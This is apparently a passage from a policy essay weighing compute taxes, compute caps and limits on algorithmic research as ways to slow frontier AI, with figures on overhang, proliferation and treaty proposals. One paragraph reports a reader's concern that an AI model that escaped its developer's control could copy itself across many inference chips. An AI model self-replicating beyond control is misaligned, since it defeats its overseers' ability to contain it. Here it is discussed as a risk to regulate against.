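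A restriction could end suddenly because a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough alarms the government. It is less clear that laboratories could then catch up. The essay suggests asking how much worse GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much worse, compute alone can't replace the missing years. Laboratories also learn from each training run how to do the next one, and successful models bring in revenue, investment, staff and useful data. A laboratory that trained smaller models under a tax would have missed some of this, so the 4 per cent lead after repeal may be too high.

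Repealing a 50 per cent tax would cut the price of a FLOP by a third overnight, so AI Impacts seems to go too far in saying that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to policies that increase the cost of compute. But a laboratory that had bought fewer chips because of the tax could not expand immediately, and even the full 22 per cent jump is small.

The essay also gives three reasons to doubt that restricting compute would speed up algorithmic research at all. It is only somewhat plausible that staff who work on scaling up training could switch to inventing algorithms, a lack of money does not seem to limit such research, and it is unclear why a laboratory would have been making less algorithmic progress than it could. These are intuitions rather than evidence, but they match the earlier point that AI laboratories already want every efficiency gain they can find. If the intuitions are right,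 the estimated 8 per cent gain is also too high, as are the estimated benefits to outsiders.

A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the more serious overhang concerns inference. The reader estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, but that a copy can run on about eight. A model that escaped its developer's control could therefore make many copies of itself if enough chips were available. A tax on training alone would not reduce this danger much, because companies could keep buying chips for inference.

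Sources also disagree about whether a sudden jump is worse than steady progress to the same level. AI Impacts thinks it is, because researchers can learn most about safety when models are already close to dangerous, and a jump would shorten that period. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's proposal, is more tentative. It argues that the risk depends heavily on how much researchers know about controlling AI when rapid progress begins. If they keep learning during a delay, a later but faster advance could be safer than an earlier and slower one. It adds that people and AI systems would have some influence over the speed, so progress need not be as fast as the hardware allows.

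### If the tax changed the rate of progress

All these figures describe one-off shifts. A laboratory that is 8 per cent more efficient because of the tax is still 8 per cent more efficient five years later, not 40 per cent. A lasting change in A's growth rate would matter much more.

Suppose the tax reduces training compute by 22 per cent but makes algorithmic efficiency, A, grow 3.3-fold a year instead of threefold. The taxed laboratory starts behind where it would have been without the tax, but gains 10 per cent a year on that baseline and passes it after about two and a half years. After five years, an outsider who copies the laboratory's methods and pays no tax has 61 per cent more effective compute than it would have had if the tax had never existed. That gain equals more than five months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

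There is little reason to expect a tax at a constant rate to leave the risk higher than before. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, such a tax lowers the level of capability but does not permanently change its growth rate. Moving more staff into efficiency research would speed up that research for a time, but as the easier ideas ran out, A would return to its old growth rate at a higher level. A tax that rose every year would keep increasing the reward for efficiency, but if it covered experiments, it would also keep making the research more expensive.

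The exception would be an accelerating loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on. Even a small early gain in A could then make later gains come sooner.

### Which danger the tax is meant to reduce

The effect on the world's most capable system depends on how far behind the best untaxed developer is. In the illustration, the taxed leader loses 54 days and an untaxed follower gains 27, so the gap shrinks by 81 days. If the follower had been less than 81 days behind, it would take the lead. But the world's best system would be more capable than without the tax only if the follower had been less than 27 days behind.

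*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. With a gap that large, an American tax of 50 per cent would narrow the American lead but not eliminate it, and the world's best system would be less capable than without the tax. A much steeper tax or a much closer rival could change this result.

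A narrower lead also leaves less time between a leading laboratory's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to careless or malicious developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown stress the importance of this period. Governments can use it to prepare, and the leader can use its better model for defence, for example by finding weaknesses in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. Defence may be much harder in biology, where even an excellent model might not quickly find a cure for an agent designed with a weaker one. In the illustration, the tax shortens a six-month warning period to a little over three months if the followers are untaxed.

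If the worry is that too many people will be able to build a dangerous model, who pays the tax matters more than its rate. How the tax ends matters most for the risk of a sudden jump, which a government could reduce by lowering the rate in steps instead of repealing the tax all at once. A permanent worldwide tax would reduce all three dangers in the illustration, because no developers would be outside it and it would never be repealed.

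### The case for spreading efficient methods

Some supporters of efficiency want the spread that worries Pilz, Heim and Brown. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, published in January 2026, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi argue that the industry has relied too much on larger models and more chips, which has priced out universities and small companies. When academics discover something, the largest companies can adopt it at a scale its inventors can't afford. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 H100 chips, costing $3.6 billion, just to answer its users' questions, and that answering them emits about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

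Efficient methods would help with both problems, provided that greater use does not cancel the energy savings. Bornstein and Bedi also see a safety benefit. If only a few companies can afford to build artificial general intelligence, the public has to trust those companies, and governments may be unable to control them. On this view, the main danger is concentrated power, which the access effect reduces. But the same effect increases the danger for someone who mainly fears that a terrorist or a careless start-up will train a dangerous model. Which view is right depends on the capability, since cheap access to a model that can design a virus is much more dangerous than cheap access to a good coding assistant.

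Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for inference. A regulator would give each large company a free annual allowance, and efficient companies could sell what they did not need. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they think limiting it would be harsh, unrealistic and harmful to research. They would make the allowances free because they fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying.

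They prove that companies in their model use fewer FLOP once each FLOP also uses up a tradable allowance. The proof keeps the relationship between FLOP and performance fixed, so it shows that companies buy less compute, not that they invent better algorithms. The allocation rule would also give a lasting reward for chips that use less power, but only a temporary one for better algorithms. A company's allowance would be proportional to the FLOP it performs, multiplied by a benchmark such as the power needed per FLOP. A company that found a way to answer questions with half the FLOP could sell its surplus at first, but its allowance would shrink when the regulator next updated the company's FLOP count.

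### A cap instead of a tax

A hard cap forbids training runs above a certain size, whatever the developer is willing to pay. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a rule, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

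A laboratory that pays a tax can still increase both its compute and its efficiency, but one that has reached a compute cap can make its training runs more effective only by improving its algorithmic efficiency (A). The cap therefore gives it a stronger reason to do efficiency research and leaves it the money that a tax would have taken. The cap need not prevent the necessary experiments, since about half of the innovations that Barnett (2025) catalogued would have been possible under a much lower cap.

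The table compares the 50 per cent tax with a cap that limits runs to a tenth of the size the laboratory would otherwise choose. It uses the same model, with ε at 0.5 and γ at 2, and expresses each change as the time ordinary progress would take to produce it if A tripled every year.

| Compared with no policy | 50% tax | Cap at a tenth of the usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's effective compute | −15% (54 days) | −78% (17 months) |
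| Outsider who copies its methods | +8% (27 days) | +115% (8 months) |
| Laboratory after the policy ends | +4% (13 days) | +47% (4 months) |
| Jump when the policy ends | +22% (67 days) | 6.8-fold (21 months) |

The cap restrains the laboratory far more but also makes the side effects much larger. These figures extrapolate the model a long way, because they assume that the laboratory more than quadruples its research spending and that this more than doubles A. The jump also assumes that enough chips are available on the day the cap ends. That is more likely under a cap than under a tax, because a capped laboratory may already have the chips and be using them for inference.

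Most of the difference comes from how much each policy cuts compute. A tax steep enough to reduce training runs to a tenth of their size would produce the same figures as the cap in this model, although the price of a FLOP would have to rise about 46-fold. Over time, however, the largest runs can keep growing about fourfold a year under a constant tax, while a fixed cap stops their growth. A would then have to rise 12-fold a year instead of threefold for effective compute to keep up with its old path.

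A cap that covers everyone and remains in force is therefore better suited to keeping the most capable system below some level. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that during a long pause, the access effect gradually allows more developers to build the models the leaders have agreed not to build. Preventing this would take worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute. AI Impacts recommends that governments decide in advance what will follow a cap, and suggests either a gradually rising cap or safety checks on each large training run. It also warns that a cap can use up the leaders' advantage over their rivals.

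### Restricting the research itself

Some advocates of limiting compute conclude that governments must also limit algorithmic research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" but says that better algorithms and hardware will make it easier to train a lethal AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI give three reasons for limiting the research.

The main problem is that ordinary algorithmic progress keeps shrinking the computing clusters that inspectors have to monitor. The draft agreement would let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what 10^24 achieves today. An unmonitored cluster could then train in a week a model like those the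 agreement now bans. Eventually, home computers might be enough.

Progress can also come in sudden leaps, which would give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of average progress. They also worry that somebody could develop a completely different kind of AI that needs far less compute.

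Article VIII of the draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

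In the illustration, the case for restricting research is nearly as strong without a tax as with one, because ordinary progress adds 200 per cent to A every year and the research prompted by the tax adds far less. If the government could prevent only that extra research, the laboratory's effective compute would fall by 18 per cent instead of 15, and outsiders would lose their 8 per cent gain.

Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". There are several objections:

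- A ban could be hard to enforce, because an algorithm is information and a small team can test many ideas on a few chips.
- It could conflict with free speech. The United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even privately, since 1946. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.
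- It would give officials power over a large area of science, and tracking researchers is a power that an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more.
- It could hold back safety research, which often uses the same methods as research on capabilities.

Market-based rules are also hard to apply to ideas. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defence of the AI Futures Project's proposal, favours cap-and-trade for several other limits but concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way. A regulator can count chips or FLOP and let companies trade permits for them, but discoveries have no comparable unit.

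Forethought questions whether the research ban is necessary. Many past efficiency gains seem to have depended on larger training runs. If future gains do too, a cap would remain effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research as well. But Forethought notes that past discoveries may be a poor guide to what researchers will find at much larger scales.

The same reasoning counts against slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, which is roughly the opposite of a compute tax. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project's plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing that progress. Forethought expects this to be difficult, because methods that work best at large scale become easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would need perhaps 100 times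 less compute than the older design, so researchers would be very likely to notice it.
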